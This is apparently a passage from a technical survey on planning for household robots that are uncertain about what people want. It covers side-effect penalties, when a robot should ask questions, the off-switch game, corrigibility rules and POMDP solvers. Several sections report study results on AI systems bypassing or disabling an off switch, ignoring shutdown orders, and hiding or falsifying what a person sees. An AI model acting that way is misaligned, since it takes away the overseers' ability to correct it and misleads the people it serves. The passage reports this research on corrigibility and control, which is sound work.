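- The true world and the mentor's behaviour are both among the agent's models.
- A program can tell from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards whether E is happening, within set limits on time and memory.
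- The rewards that the agent actually receives never fall below some positive number.

The results also don't establish how long the agent needs, and the general agent requires far too much computation to run. The protection applies only to events that have not happened before. If the mentor once steers the robot over a jigsaw by mistake, that event has a precedent, and the robot may repeat it whenever doing so leads to more reward.

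### When caution blocks the work

Maximin can leave a robot doing nothing, as the napping example showed, and so can a penalty with a large λ. One response is to limit in advance how much of the task the robot may give up. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, give their agent one reward function for the task and another for side effects. The agent first finds the highest possible task reward, then picks the least damaging plan whose task reward is within a slack δ of it.

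For the jigsaw, a slack of 3 is enough for the robot to go through the hall. With a slack of 2, it drives over the jigsaw however much the person minds. Slack therefore limits how much the robot loses on the task, but not how much damage it does, and Saisubramanian and colleagues intend it for side effects that are undesirable rather than catastrophic.

They compute the smallest slack that avoids all known side effects by solving the task twice, once with every action available and once without the harmful ones. In simulated box-pushing and driving, this slack was typically within 15% of the expected cost of the task, and varying it from 40% to 100% of the computed value changed the task cost only slightly. Caution added little to the task cost in these simulations, but the grids had room for detours. Their agent also had to learn the penalty for side effects from feedback. Until feedback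 arrives, an engineer could use one of the general penalties instead.

When every route changes something, Zhang and colleagues' robot has no safe plan and has to ask. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh choose questions so that the robot asks about as few side effects as possible before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. This settles what the robot may do, leaving aside the burden of asking. A robot that can neither ask nor find a safe plan has to stop.

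### Changes the state does not represent

The original household robot's map shows the jigsaw as flat floor, so reward functions and side-effect penalties defined on the map's states cannot protect it. Zhang and colleagues' linear program also permits the robot to cross the jigsaw, because crossing changes none of the listed features. Shah and colleagues' method infers what people care about from what they have left intact, so it cannot help when the map contains no jigsaw.

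Feedback doesn't solve the problem either. Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated their box-pushing test after removing the surface type from the agent's state, so it could no longer tell rug from bare floor. The agent now received a penalty in the same recorded state on some occasions but not others, and it became worse at avoiding damage.

One remedy is to be cautious about a coarser feature that the map does contain. The map shows the sitting room but not what is on its floor. If the engineer adds "the robot has entered the sitting room" as an unknown feature, Zhang and colleagues' planner stays out until the person has given permission. This protects the jigsaw and anything else in the room, with a penalty of 3 per delivery until she answers. But permission given on a day when the carpet is clear doesn't cover the day she starts a jigsaw, so the engineer would have to make it expire.

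Cohen and Hutter's agent relies on its raw record instead of a map. If the robot stores its camera images, a program could check for "driving over a patch that looks like this", even though no one has mentioned jigsaws. But almost every image is new in some respect, so a very pessimistic robot may hand over nearly every decision at first, and the theory gives no time limit for this.

The person can also change the house to suit the robot. In Saisubramanian and colleagues' second method, environment shaping, the agent shows a person sample routes from its current plan. The person estimates the damage and picks the modification whose benefit most exceeds its cost, such as moving a table or rolling up a rug. The agent then plans again, and the modification stays only if it reduces the damage and the agent can still do its task within the allowed slack. In the jigsaw household, she sees that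 a route crosses the sitting-room carpet and moves the jigsaw to a table. The robot can then take the short route without causing harm, but because its model hasn't changed, she has to look at the routes again the next time she leaves something on the floor.

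## Deciding when to ask and when to defer

Environment shaping works because the person looks at a route before the robot drives it. The robot can also start the exchange by asking a question. If the engineer adds the question to the robot's actions, gives it a penalty and treats the answer as an observation, the planner can work out when asking is worth the interruption.

### The value of a question

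Let p be the robot's probability that the person minds about the jigsaw. Suppose asking her reduces the reward by 1 and she answers correctly. The robot then takes the short route if she does not mind and the long route if she does, so the expected reward from asking is 10(1 − p) + 7p − 1 = 9 − 3p.

| Action | Expected reward | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short route | 10 − 20p | below 0.06 |
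| Ask | 9 − 3p | between 0.06 and 0.67 |
| Take the long route | 7 | above 0.67 |

The exact limits are 1/17 and 2/3. Asking helps most at p = 0.15, where the two routes are equally good. There it raises the expected reward from 7 to 8.55. If the penalty for asking were more than 2.55, the robot would never ask.

An answer that stays valid for ten deliveries is worth more, so the robot should ask whenever p is between about 0.006 and 0.97. An unreliable answer is worth less, so if she gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the range shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.39.

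A robot whose model omits the concern acts as though p were 0. Like the original household robot, it never asks, no matter how little effort the question takes or how reliable the answer would be. An engineer who wants such a robot to ask has to add the concern to the model or use some other rule to trigger questions.

Deciding whether to ask also requires an estimate of how reliable the answers are. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, make this reliability part of the hidden state. Their agent can take an "ask" action to get a suggested action from an adviser, modeled as Boltzmann-rational with unknown rationality λ. The agent keeps a belief over five values of λ, from 0 (random advice) to 10 (almost always the best action), and can allow for an adviser who tires or recovers. To avoid overburdening the adviser, the model penalizes each request and limits the total with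 a counter in the visible state.

The reliability model was tested on Tag, a benchmark in which a robot hunts a moving opponent, with advice arriving at every step. Without advice, the robot scored −10.7 on average. With a poor adviser (λ = 1), a robot that took the advice at face value averaged −13.7, while one that learned the adviser's reliability averaged −8.0. With a good adviser (λ = 5), the robot that took the advice at face value averaged −3.3, and the one that learned the adviser's reliability averaged −2.8.

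### Asking for the right action

People find it easier to say what a robot should do than to put a number on a reward. *Reinforcement learning with limited reinforcement* (Doshi-Velez, Pineau and Roy, 2012) builds on this with policy queries, in which the agent asks an expert which action is best at that moment. The hidden state contains both the state of the world and the model m, which consists of the transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards.

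Exact planning in such a large POMDP is intractable, so they use the Bayes risk of each action a:

BR(a) = Σ_m p(m) [Q_m(b_m, a) − Q_m(b_m, a*_m)]

Here Q_m(b_m, a) is the value of action a if m is the right model, b_m is the belief about the world under m, and a*_m is the best action under m. The risk is zero if action a is best under every model and negative otherwise. The agent finds the action with the smallest expected loss and asks a question if that loss is larger than the cost of a query.

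In the jigsaw household, the expected loss is 17p for the short route and 3(1 − p) for the long one. With a query cost of 1, the robot asks when both losses are above 1, which is again when p is between 0.06 and 0.67.

The agreement fails when an answer is useful beyond the current step, because the rule assumes that all doubt about the model disappears after that step. Suppose the robot has ten deliveries to make and p is 0.01. A lasting answer would give a net gain of 0.7, but the rule includes only the loss of 0.17 on this delivery, so the robot does not ask. The rule also never makes the robot wait and watch the person walk to the study, because it does not choose ordinary actions in order to learn about the model.

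The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw 50 possible POMDPs from the prior and solve each one roughly.
2. At each step, compute the Bayes risk of every action, and either act or ask.
3. After an answer, lower the weight of each model whose own best action differs from it. The tests assumed a 30% chance of error, so a single conflicting answer does not eliminate a model.
4. Every 100 steps, draw new models that fit the record so far.

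On six benchmark problems with 2 to 26 states, the agent performed steadily from the start and generally asked less as it learned. An agent that could not ask ended with a reward 60 lower on the tiger problem and 125 lower on a grid world. The expert was a program that had solved the true model, so these results do not measure how well people answer. Learning rewards from queries alone started to become intractable in problems larger than the 26-state one.

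Doshi-Velez and colleagues also prove that the agent makes only finitely many queries. Each answer is evidence against at least one model, because the agent asks only when its models disagree. So a robot whose models all recommend the short route never asks about it.

Their implementation has one trigger that does not depend on expected loss, which makes the agent ask whenever the weights of all its models fall below a threshold. An engineer could extend this by treating the person's unprompted orders as answers. If she kept ordering the robot to take the long route, every model's weight would fall, and the robot would eventually ask even though none of its models predicted a benefit from asking.

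### Asking about a particular fact

Asking "Is that all you want?" often fails. In both *Goal Alignment* (2023) and *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan trace this to the person's beliefs about the robot and the task. Someone who asks for tea would never specify that it should contain water, because she cannot imagine tea without it. She would answer "yes" and still be unhappy if the robot left the water out.

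The setting is deterministic planning, where a state is a list of true facts and a goal is a set of facts to achieve. The stated goal is part of a larger true goal. The stated goal is misaligned if some plan achieves it in the robot's model without achieving the true goal.

In one example, a user asks a robot for tea and tells it to fetch a ladder, climb up and take the good leaves from the cupboard. The robot can't climb ladders, but it can simulate this plan in its model of what the user believes and list the facts that would be true at the end. If the user's plan achieves what they want, the true goal must be in that list. The list will also contain side effects, such as where the ladder ends up, so the robot has to ask which facts matter.

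The robot needs to ask only about facts that would be true at the end of the person's plan but not at the end of its own. Suppose the person imagines the robot lifting the box over the shoe rack and going through the hall. Her plan ends with the box in the study, the shoe rack in place and the jigsaw intact. The robot can't lift the box that high, and its short route would get the box to the study and leave the shoe rack in place, but break up the jigsaw. It therefore needs to ask only whether the jigsaw has to stay intact.

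With this question, the robot raises something she hadn't thought to say, which it couldn't do with an open question. But the method needs a model of what she believes about the robot, and Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that she and the robot describe the world with the same set of facts. If "jigsaw intact" isn't in that set, the robot can't ask about it.

### Comparing two routes on a neglected feature

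A robot that has learned from demonstrations can ask about features the demonstrations didn't settle. In an earlier study by Merker and colleagues, the robot named the neglected feature and requested new demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces those demonstrations with an easier task for the person, picking the better of two movements.

They first sort the features into three groups and adjust the robot's belief about each group's weights:

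- For features that the person demonstrated carefully, the robot keeps what it learned.
- For features that matter but that the person neglected, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, it concentrates its belief near a weight of zero.

The robot then picks the pair of movements whose comparison it expects to be most informative about the weights. Since nearly all its uncertainty is about the neglected features, it tends to pick movements that differ in those. It also tells the person which features to focus on, and interprets her answer as a judgement about those features alone.

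In simulation with a robot arm, the adjusted belief beat standard active preference learning by up to 30.8%, with the largest gains when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with people, the adjusted belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone.

As in the earlier study, the language model may dismiss a feature that matters. The explanations can also hide a concern. If the robot tells the person to judge only speed and noise, but she picks the hall because of the jigsaw, the robot attributes her choice to speed or noise.

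### Learning when to call for help

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) train a robot to learn from experience when to ask for help. The robot explores tunnels, supervised by a remote operator who can send it a new waypoint. They model the choice as a POMDP with two actions, carrying on and requesting help. The hidden state includes the operator's expertise and whether help would be useful at that moment. They use a neural network to summarise recent observations instead of maintaining an explicit belief over the hidden state.

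The reward depends on how much new area the robot explores:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The explored area grows | 1 |
| The explored area does not grow | −1 |
| Request, then help that leads to progress | Between 6 and 11, rising with the area gained |
| Request, then help that leads to no progress | −1 |
| Request without a response, and the robot makes progress anyway | −1 |
| Request without a response, and the robot stays stuck | 1 |

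The training data came from 134 simulated missions. In a study with a physical robot, the learned policy explored more efficiently than a fixed rule that raised an alert whenever the robot stopped making progress. It also reduced the operators' workload, and novices benefited most.

The designers judged help by whether it led to progress, and this determines what the robot can learn to ask about. A robot that drives smoothly over a jigsaw puzzle is making progress, so it would learn that it needed no help. To cover such cases, an engineer would have to include the person's later complaints in the reward.

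### The off-switch game

A robot can also announce what it is about to do and let the person stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse when a robot has reason to allow this. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, who knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over U, and chooses among three moves:

| Robot's move | Payoff if the person would allow the action | Payoff if she would stop it |
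|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Both players receive the same payoff. A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Waiting is therefore never worse than either of the other two moves. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better, even when the robot is very confident that the action is good.

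In the jigsaw example, "stop" means that the robot takes the hall instead, and all values are relative to taking the hall. Crossing is worth 3 if she does not mind and −17 if she does. If p is the probability that she minds, crossing at once is worth 3 − 20p on average and waiting is worth 3(1 − p). Waiting beats the better of crossing at once and taking the hall by the smaller of 17p and 3(1 − p), which are the two expected losses in the Bayes-risk rule. Deferring to a rational person has the same value as asking her a free question.

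The advantage of waiting depends on the person's choice carrying information about U. If she stopped the robot at random, waiting would never be better than following the robot's own best guess. Real people fall between random and perfectly rational choice. The table below uses a Boltzmann-rational person, with β as before (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reverse the scale).

| β | Chance that she allows a harmless crossing | Chance that she allows a harmful one | The robot waits when p is between |
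|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.0002 | 0.03 and 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.08 and 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | never |

Below the range the robot crosses without waiting, and above it the robot takes the hall. For a belief about U that follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting is

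Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of her approval rises with U, and C is the event that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and her competence. The second is what the robot would lose if she overrode it at random. When the robot is sure and the person is unreliable, the second term is larger, so the robot should not defer. This can be right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the child an off switch.

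An engineer could make a robot more deferential by exaggerating its uncertainty, but this would also make it less useful. In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty reduced its usefulness more sharply when it had more actions to choose from.

The result has two further limits. First, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot that could learn U some other way might disable the switch, find out, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what other information the robot can get, as well as on how well calibrated it is. Second, when the model omits the person's concern, p = 0 and waiting has no advantage, so any delay or chance of human error makes acting at once the better move. Carey's robots with faulty reward functions ignored shutdown orders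 for a similar reason.

### When the person and the robot see different things

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files and an assistant writes the code. She knows whether her operating system is old or new, while the assistant knows whether its code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

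| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, she learns nothing about the code. Her best response is to let it run on the new system and stop it on the old one, for an average payoff of 1. Suppose the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. She then knows that any code awaiting approval is modern, and she allows it only on the new system. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

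An assistant that knows nothing the person doesn't loses nothing by always deferring to her. When the person learns more, the best assistant sometimes defers less. In a variant with three system versions, the best assistant always defers when she sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, it runs one type of code without asking, because her extra knowledge makes a better combination of decisions possible. The average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

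The same is true of messages. If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, enlarging that set sometimes makes it optimal for the assistant to defer less. Garber and colleagues say they do not know how often this happens in practice.

Bypassing the person in these games maximises the payoff she shares with the assistant, but it can still harm her because, as Garber and colleagues point out, the payoff function may not capture everything she wants. Suppose running legacy code also deletes a log she wanted to keep, and the payoffs omit this. An assistant that bypasses her skips the one step at which she could have objected.

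### When the robot has reason to hide things

A robot that shares a person's goal may still leave them poorly informed. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* defines an interfering action as one that gives the person less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the same reward. The paper identifies three reasons why a helpful robot might choose one.

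An assistant may hide information to pass on what it knows. For example, a person asks for a list of available versions of some software, and the assistant knows which ones will work with her other programs but has no other way to tell her. Its best option is to hide the versions that won't work. She learns more from the shortened list than from the full one if she knows the assistant does this, but otherwise she loses information.

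An assistant may change what a person sees to find out what she wants. For example, a person is choosing between two computers for a job, and she cares a lot about whether a computer has a graphics processor but only a little about the brand of its main processor. Neither computer has a graphics processor, so the assistant would learn only her weak preference from her choice. If it makes one appear to have a graphics processor, it learns her strong preference, which it can use in later decisions.

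An assistant can sometimes make a person's choice easier by giving her less information. Suppose she must choose between two command options, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better option, which she then expects to be worth 4. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The manual does worse because it leaves her nearly indifferent when the difference is only 1, and she then often picks the wrong option.

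A good enough communication channel from the assistant to the person removes the first reason, and channels in both directions remove the second. According to the paper, though, real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them. The third reason remains even when neither has private information, because it comes from the person's mistakes.

Hiding information is especially risky when the model leaves out something a person cares about, because the assistant uses the rewards it knows about to decide what information she can do without. A household robot that leaves "unimportant" objects out of its report might leave out a jigsaw she cares about.

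### Deference as a fixed rule

An engineer can instead make deference a rule that does not depend on what the robot believes. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. The robot maximises a weighted sum of five rewards:

1. Deference: 1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
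2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if everything it tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a version of attainable utility preservation, calculated from the robot's belief.
5. The task itself, with a reward between −B and B.

The weights α₁ to α₅ fall steeply enough that no gain lower on the list can make up for a loss higher up. Acting without approval loses 2α₁ on the first reward and can gain at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ on the others, so the robot always waits if

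α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅.

The engineer calls such an ordering lexicographic, because a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then by their second. The model extends a standard POMDP in the same way a ρ-POMDP does, because two of its rewards depend on the belief.

Nayebi proves that in a single round this robot always waits, no matter what it believes or how error-prone the person is. This holds even when p = 0, so a household robot with no jigsaw in its model would still propose the short route and give the person a chance to refuse.

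Nayebi shows that a robot can defer perfectly and still do harm on average. The proof that deferring is beneficial assumes a vigilant person, who stops the robot whenever the evidence available to her makes stopping the better choice.

The conditions for the many-round guarantee are hard to meet. In the 2025 version, each safety margin must exceed 2B_max γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is the sum of the first four weights and Bα₅. The margin for caution is less than α₄, while B_max is more than 4α₄, so the condition holds only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9. At that level, the robot gives little weight to anything past its next step. Nayebi also lists continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, as an open problem for the caution reward.

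### Choosing between the two

A robot that defers because it is uncertain takes up little of people's time, since it interrupts only when an answer could change its plan. But this kind of deference fails when the robot's model is wrong. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about human preferences would treat a request to shut down as credible evidence that continuing would turn out badly. A robot can draw this conclusion only if its model includes some way for things to turn out badly.

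A fixed rule still works in that case, but the person has to approve everything. Let q be the share of deliveries on which the short route would violate a concern that the model omits, and let v be the share of those violations that she catches. If each approval counts as a loss of 1, the rule gains 17qv − 1 per delivery compared with a robot that crosses without asking. The gain is positive when q is above 0.06 if she catches every violation, and when q is above 0.12 if she catches only half. The 0.06 threshold matches the lower limit for asking in the first table, but that limit applies to p, which comes from the robot's belief and is zero for an omitted concern. Here q is the engineer's estimate of how often the model is wrong.

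The severity of the harm matters as much as its frequency. If the penalty for a violation were 1,000 instead of 17, the rule would be worth following at a q of one in a thousand. A fixed rule therefore suits actions that could do serious or permanent damage, while routine choices can be left to the calculation with p. Obeying an order to stop is even less of a burden, because it requires no approval in advance.

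Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar division by proof. A robot stays under the supervision of an imperfect person only if it represents its uncertainty about what that person wants. For shutdown, they give the instruction absolute priority over the task. An ordinary numerical reward can't express that priority if the task reward has no upper limit. Nayebi can use finite weights because the task reward in that model never exceeds B.

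Benavoli and colleagues also point out that asking questions can make a robot defer less. Suppose the robot asks the person to choose between a quick delivery and a quiet one, and she regards the two as incomparable. If it forces her to pick, she may answer differently on different days. The robot then concludes that she makes mistakes, so it defers to her less. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people answer that they can't compare the options.

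Under either approach, the person can catch only what the robot shows her. If she has forgotten that the jigsaw is on the carpet, the question "May I take the short route?" won't remind her, and a robot that reports from its map will tell her the floor is flat. If the robot sends a camera image of the floor with the question, she can see the jigsaw even though the robot's model leaves it out.

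## Choosing a planning algorithm the robot can run in time

The calculations about asking and deferring involved one yes/no preference and two or three plans, so an engineer could do them by hand. In a real house, the robot has to weigh the same trade-offs over thousands of positions and many possible concerns while the person is still willing to wait. If no algorithm can solve the model in that time, the engineer will have to simplify it, and uncertain concerns are among the easiest parts to remove.

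### How hard planning is in the worst case

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning exactly for a POMDP over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for the hardest of these problems. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) point out in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that exact planning is PSPACE-hard even when observations are deterministic. Approximate planning is also hard in the worst case.

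Planning doesn't become easier when the robot can see the world and only θ, the person's hidden preferences, is unknown. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward in a hidden-goal MDP is PSPACE-complete, even when the world is deterministic. For ordinary POMDPs, a deterministic world lowers the difficulty to NP-complete, but it doesn't help here because the person's choices can be random.

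The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. A person secretly picks one clause of a logical formula as her goal, and she and the assistant take turns setting the formula's variables to true or false. She sets hers at random. The assistant earns 1 if her clause comes out true, so it can average 1 only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true whatever she does. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Her actions reveal nothing about her goal until it is too late, and Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological". Someone who walks round a jigsaw reveals a good deal about her goal, which is why the faster algorithms below often work.

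Other papers show that planning can't be fast if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. These lower bounds lost their support in October 2026, when OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation of the hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. One of the bounds concerns POMDPs whose observations are informative enough to tell any two beliefs about the state apart. According to Dobson and colleagues, Golowich and colleagues (2022) found an algorithm for these that runs in quasipolynomial time, meaning that the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. They also showed that no algorithm could do much better if the hypothesis held. Dobson and colleagues still cite this lower bound, but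 it no longer rules out a polynomial-time algorithm. The PSPACE results don't depend on the hypothesis.

In November 2026, Dobson and colleagues extended quasipolynomial planning to decodable POMDPs. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. Suppose the robot sees the person walk to the study once per step, with β = 0.5. It can guess "minds" after 85% of her detours and "does not mind" otherwise. This guess is right about 85% of the time under either preference, so ρ is about 0.85.

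After enough steps, such a guesser is almost certain to have been right recently. If the planner could identify the last correct guess, it could compute its belief exactly from that point and discard all earlier history. It can't identify that guess, so it stores the recent history and a probability distribution over how long ago the guess happened. An engineer can compute the best ρ quickly with a linear program.

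The guarantee is of theoretical interest so far. One example is a ten-step problem with two states, two observations and three actions, in which each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the engineer accepts a total loss of 0.5. With ρ = 0.85, the bound on the number of recent histories is 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion. The condition is also hard to meet when there are many preferences. If the robot observes one of five human actions per step, ρ can't exceed 5 divided by the number of preferences, because the guesser has only five possible clues. With 1,024 preferences, ρ is at most 0.005, and the planner would have to remember the whole run.

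### How the household model grows

Suppose the robot's world has 10,000 states, covering its position, the doors and whatever it is carrying. The engineer adds ten yes/no variables for what the person might mind, such as the jigsaw, noise or wet wheels. These variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the POMDP has 10.24 million joint states.

If the robot sees the world state, its belief needs to cover only the 1,024 combinations. Updating it takes 1,024 multiplications after each human action, which is negligible. Models that separate the observed and hidden parts of the state this way are called mixed-observability MDPs. If the robot can't see the sitting-room floor, the belief grows again because it must also cover the floor's possible states.

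Updating beliefs is easier than planning. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) note in *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* that robots could already track beliefs over a million states in real time in the 1990s, while exact planning appeared infeasible beyond a few dozen states. Planning is harder because a plan has to specify what to do after every possible observation. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and 14.3 million four-step plans. Exact algorithms discard plans that are never best, but too many remain for them to handle.

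An assistance game also greatly increases the number of choices the planner must consider. When the game is reduced to a POMDP, the planner must choose a decision rule for the person at every step, giving an action for each preference the person might have. With five human actions and ten possible preferences, there are 5¹⁰ rules, about 9.8 million. With all 1,024 combinations of those preferences, the number of rules has 716 digits.

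An engineer can often shrink the problem before choosing an algorithm. If only three of the ten concerns could affect any route the robot might take on this delivery, the planner needs to consider only eight combinations.

### Point-based value iteration

Robotics researchers got past the limits of exact planning by settling for good plans rather than optimal ones. In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, Kurniawati (2021) credits sampling-based approximate solvers with making POMDPs practical for many robots since the early 2000s. Point-based value iteration, one of the oldest of these solvers, plans only for a sample of beliefs and relies on nearby beliefs having similar best plans.

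The value of any fixed plan is a list of numbers, one per state, called an α-vector. In the jigsaw household, with a reward of −1 for asking and a reliable answer, the short route has the vector (10, −10), for "does not mind" and "minds". The long route has (7, 7), and asking first has (9, 6). A plan's value at a belief is the average of its numbers, weighted by the belief:

| Belief that she minds | Short route | Ask first | Long route | Vector kept |
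|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 7 | Short route |
| 0.2 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 7 | Ask first |
| 0.9 | −8.0 | 6.3 | 7 | Long route |

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a small set of beliefs, often just the starting belief.
2. At each belief in the set, try every action. For each observation that might follow, pick the stored vector that is best for the resulting belief, and combine these into a vector for the action.
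3. Keep only the best vector for each belief, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until they have looked far enough ahead.
4. Simulate actions and observations to find new beliefs that the robot could reach, add those likely to reduce the error most, and go back to step 2.

The algorithm stores at most one vector per sampled belief, so the number of plans can't exceed the number of beliefs. But if it samples the wrong beliefs, it can discard a useful plan. If it sampled only the beliefs 0 and 1, for example, it would keep the vectors for the two routes and discard "ask first". The robot would then never ask, even at a belief of 0.2, where asking is worth 1.4 more than any other option.

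Pineau and colleagues prove that the error is at most (R_max − R_min) δ / (1 − γ)², where δ is the largest distance from any belief to the nearest one in the set. For rewards between −10 and 10 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 2,000δ. Reducing the bound to 2 would take about 1,000 evenly spaced beliefs for a single yes/no preference. The bound is pessimistic, though, and in their experiments the algorithm sometimes did well with fewer beliefs than states.

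They tested it on three mazes with up to 92 states and on Tag, the pursuit benchmark, with 870 states. In the mazes, it found better policies within seconds than a simpler approximation did, while an exact algorithm completed only a few rounds. With more computing time, its performance sometimes dipped before improving again.

The joint household model is far beyond this scale. A vector for 10.24 million states takes 82 megabytes, so a thousand of them would need 82 gigabytes. The engineer also has to run the algorithm again whenever the model changes, for example when the person draws a jigsaw on the map.

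### Solving assistance games without listing the person's rules

Malik and colleagues get rid of the 9.8 million rules by exploiting the fact that the person knows θ. Once the robot's response to each of her actions is fixed, working out what she would do is an ordinary calculation, so the planner doesn't have to search over rules for her. Their modified Bellman update works backwards from the last step:

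1. Take a candidate plan for the robot, which consists of an action now and a continuation for each thing the person might do.
2. For every world state and every preference, calculate what each of her actions would be worth if the robot then followed that continuation.
3. Predict her choice, either as the best action or by Boltzmann probabilities.
4. Use this prediction to calculate the value of the robot's plan.

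Suppose the person walks to the study, and the robot then delivers the box by whichever way she went. If she minds, the detour totals 14 and walking straight across totals −20. If she does not mind, the totals are 14 and 20. She therefore goes round if she minds and across if not. With five actions and ten preferences, the calculation takes 50 numbers per world state and robot plan. Malik and colleagues prove that the update preserves the best joint solution. The update also covers people who make mistakes, as long as their choices depend on these totals.

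They timed the exact version in 2018 on their cooking game, with the number of possible recipes playing the part of the number of preferences:

| Recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
| 3 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 s |

A plan needs a continuation for each human action, so the number of plans still rises steeply with the number of ingredients. With three ingredients instead of two, the modified update took five seconds, and the standard one hadn't finished after two hours. For larger games, Malik and colleagues used the same idea in approximate solvers, and one of the games they solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

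Even a fast planner's success depends on how the person behaves. When simulated people taught the robot through their choices, as the joint solution expects, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time. When simulated people acted as though they were alone, the pair succeeded about 70% of the time if the people were rational and 40% if they made mistakes. Malik and colleagues found some signs of teaching in a small pilot with real people, but they describe this evidence as very preliminary.

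### Hindsight optimisation

An engineer can save much more time by letting the robot assume that it will learn θ right after its next action. Each preference then becomes a separate MDP with no hidden state. The method, called hindsight optimisation or QMDP, takes three steps:

1. Before operation, solve one MDP for each θ to get Q(s, a; θ), the value of taking action a and then acting perfectly for that preference.
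2. At each decision, choose the action with the highest Σ_θ b(θ) Q(s, a; θ).
3. Watch what the person does, update the belief and repeat.

For the household, this means 1,024 MDPs with 10,000 states each. With five actions, four possible outcomes per action and 100 sweeps through the states, that is about 20 billion multiplications, which might take an ordinary computer a minute. Each decision then takes about 5,000 multiplications.

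*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) applied hindsight optimisation to shared control, where a person steers a robot arm that helps without knowing her goal. The usual approach helped only once the system was confident of one goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) tested this approach on an arm that feeds people, where the possible goals were bites of food on a plate. The approach assisted only 31% of the time and took an average of 29.4 seconds to become confident enough to start. Hindsight optimisation helped from the beginning, because turning the fork and moving towards the plate brings the arm closer to every bite.

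People finished faster and with less joystick input using hindsight optimisation than with the older approach. Their opinions were mixed in the 2015 study, and some disliked giving up control. In the 2017 study, they preferred it for feeding but not for a simpler grasping task. In a gift-wrapping task shared with a robot, people spent less time idle and less time in collisions with the robot, though results for total time were mixed.

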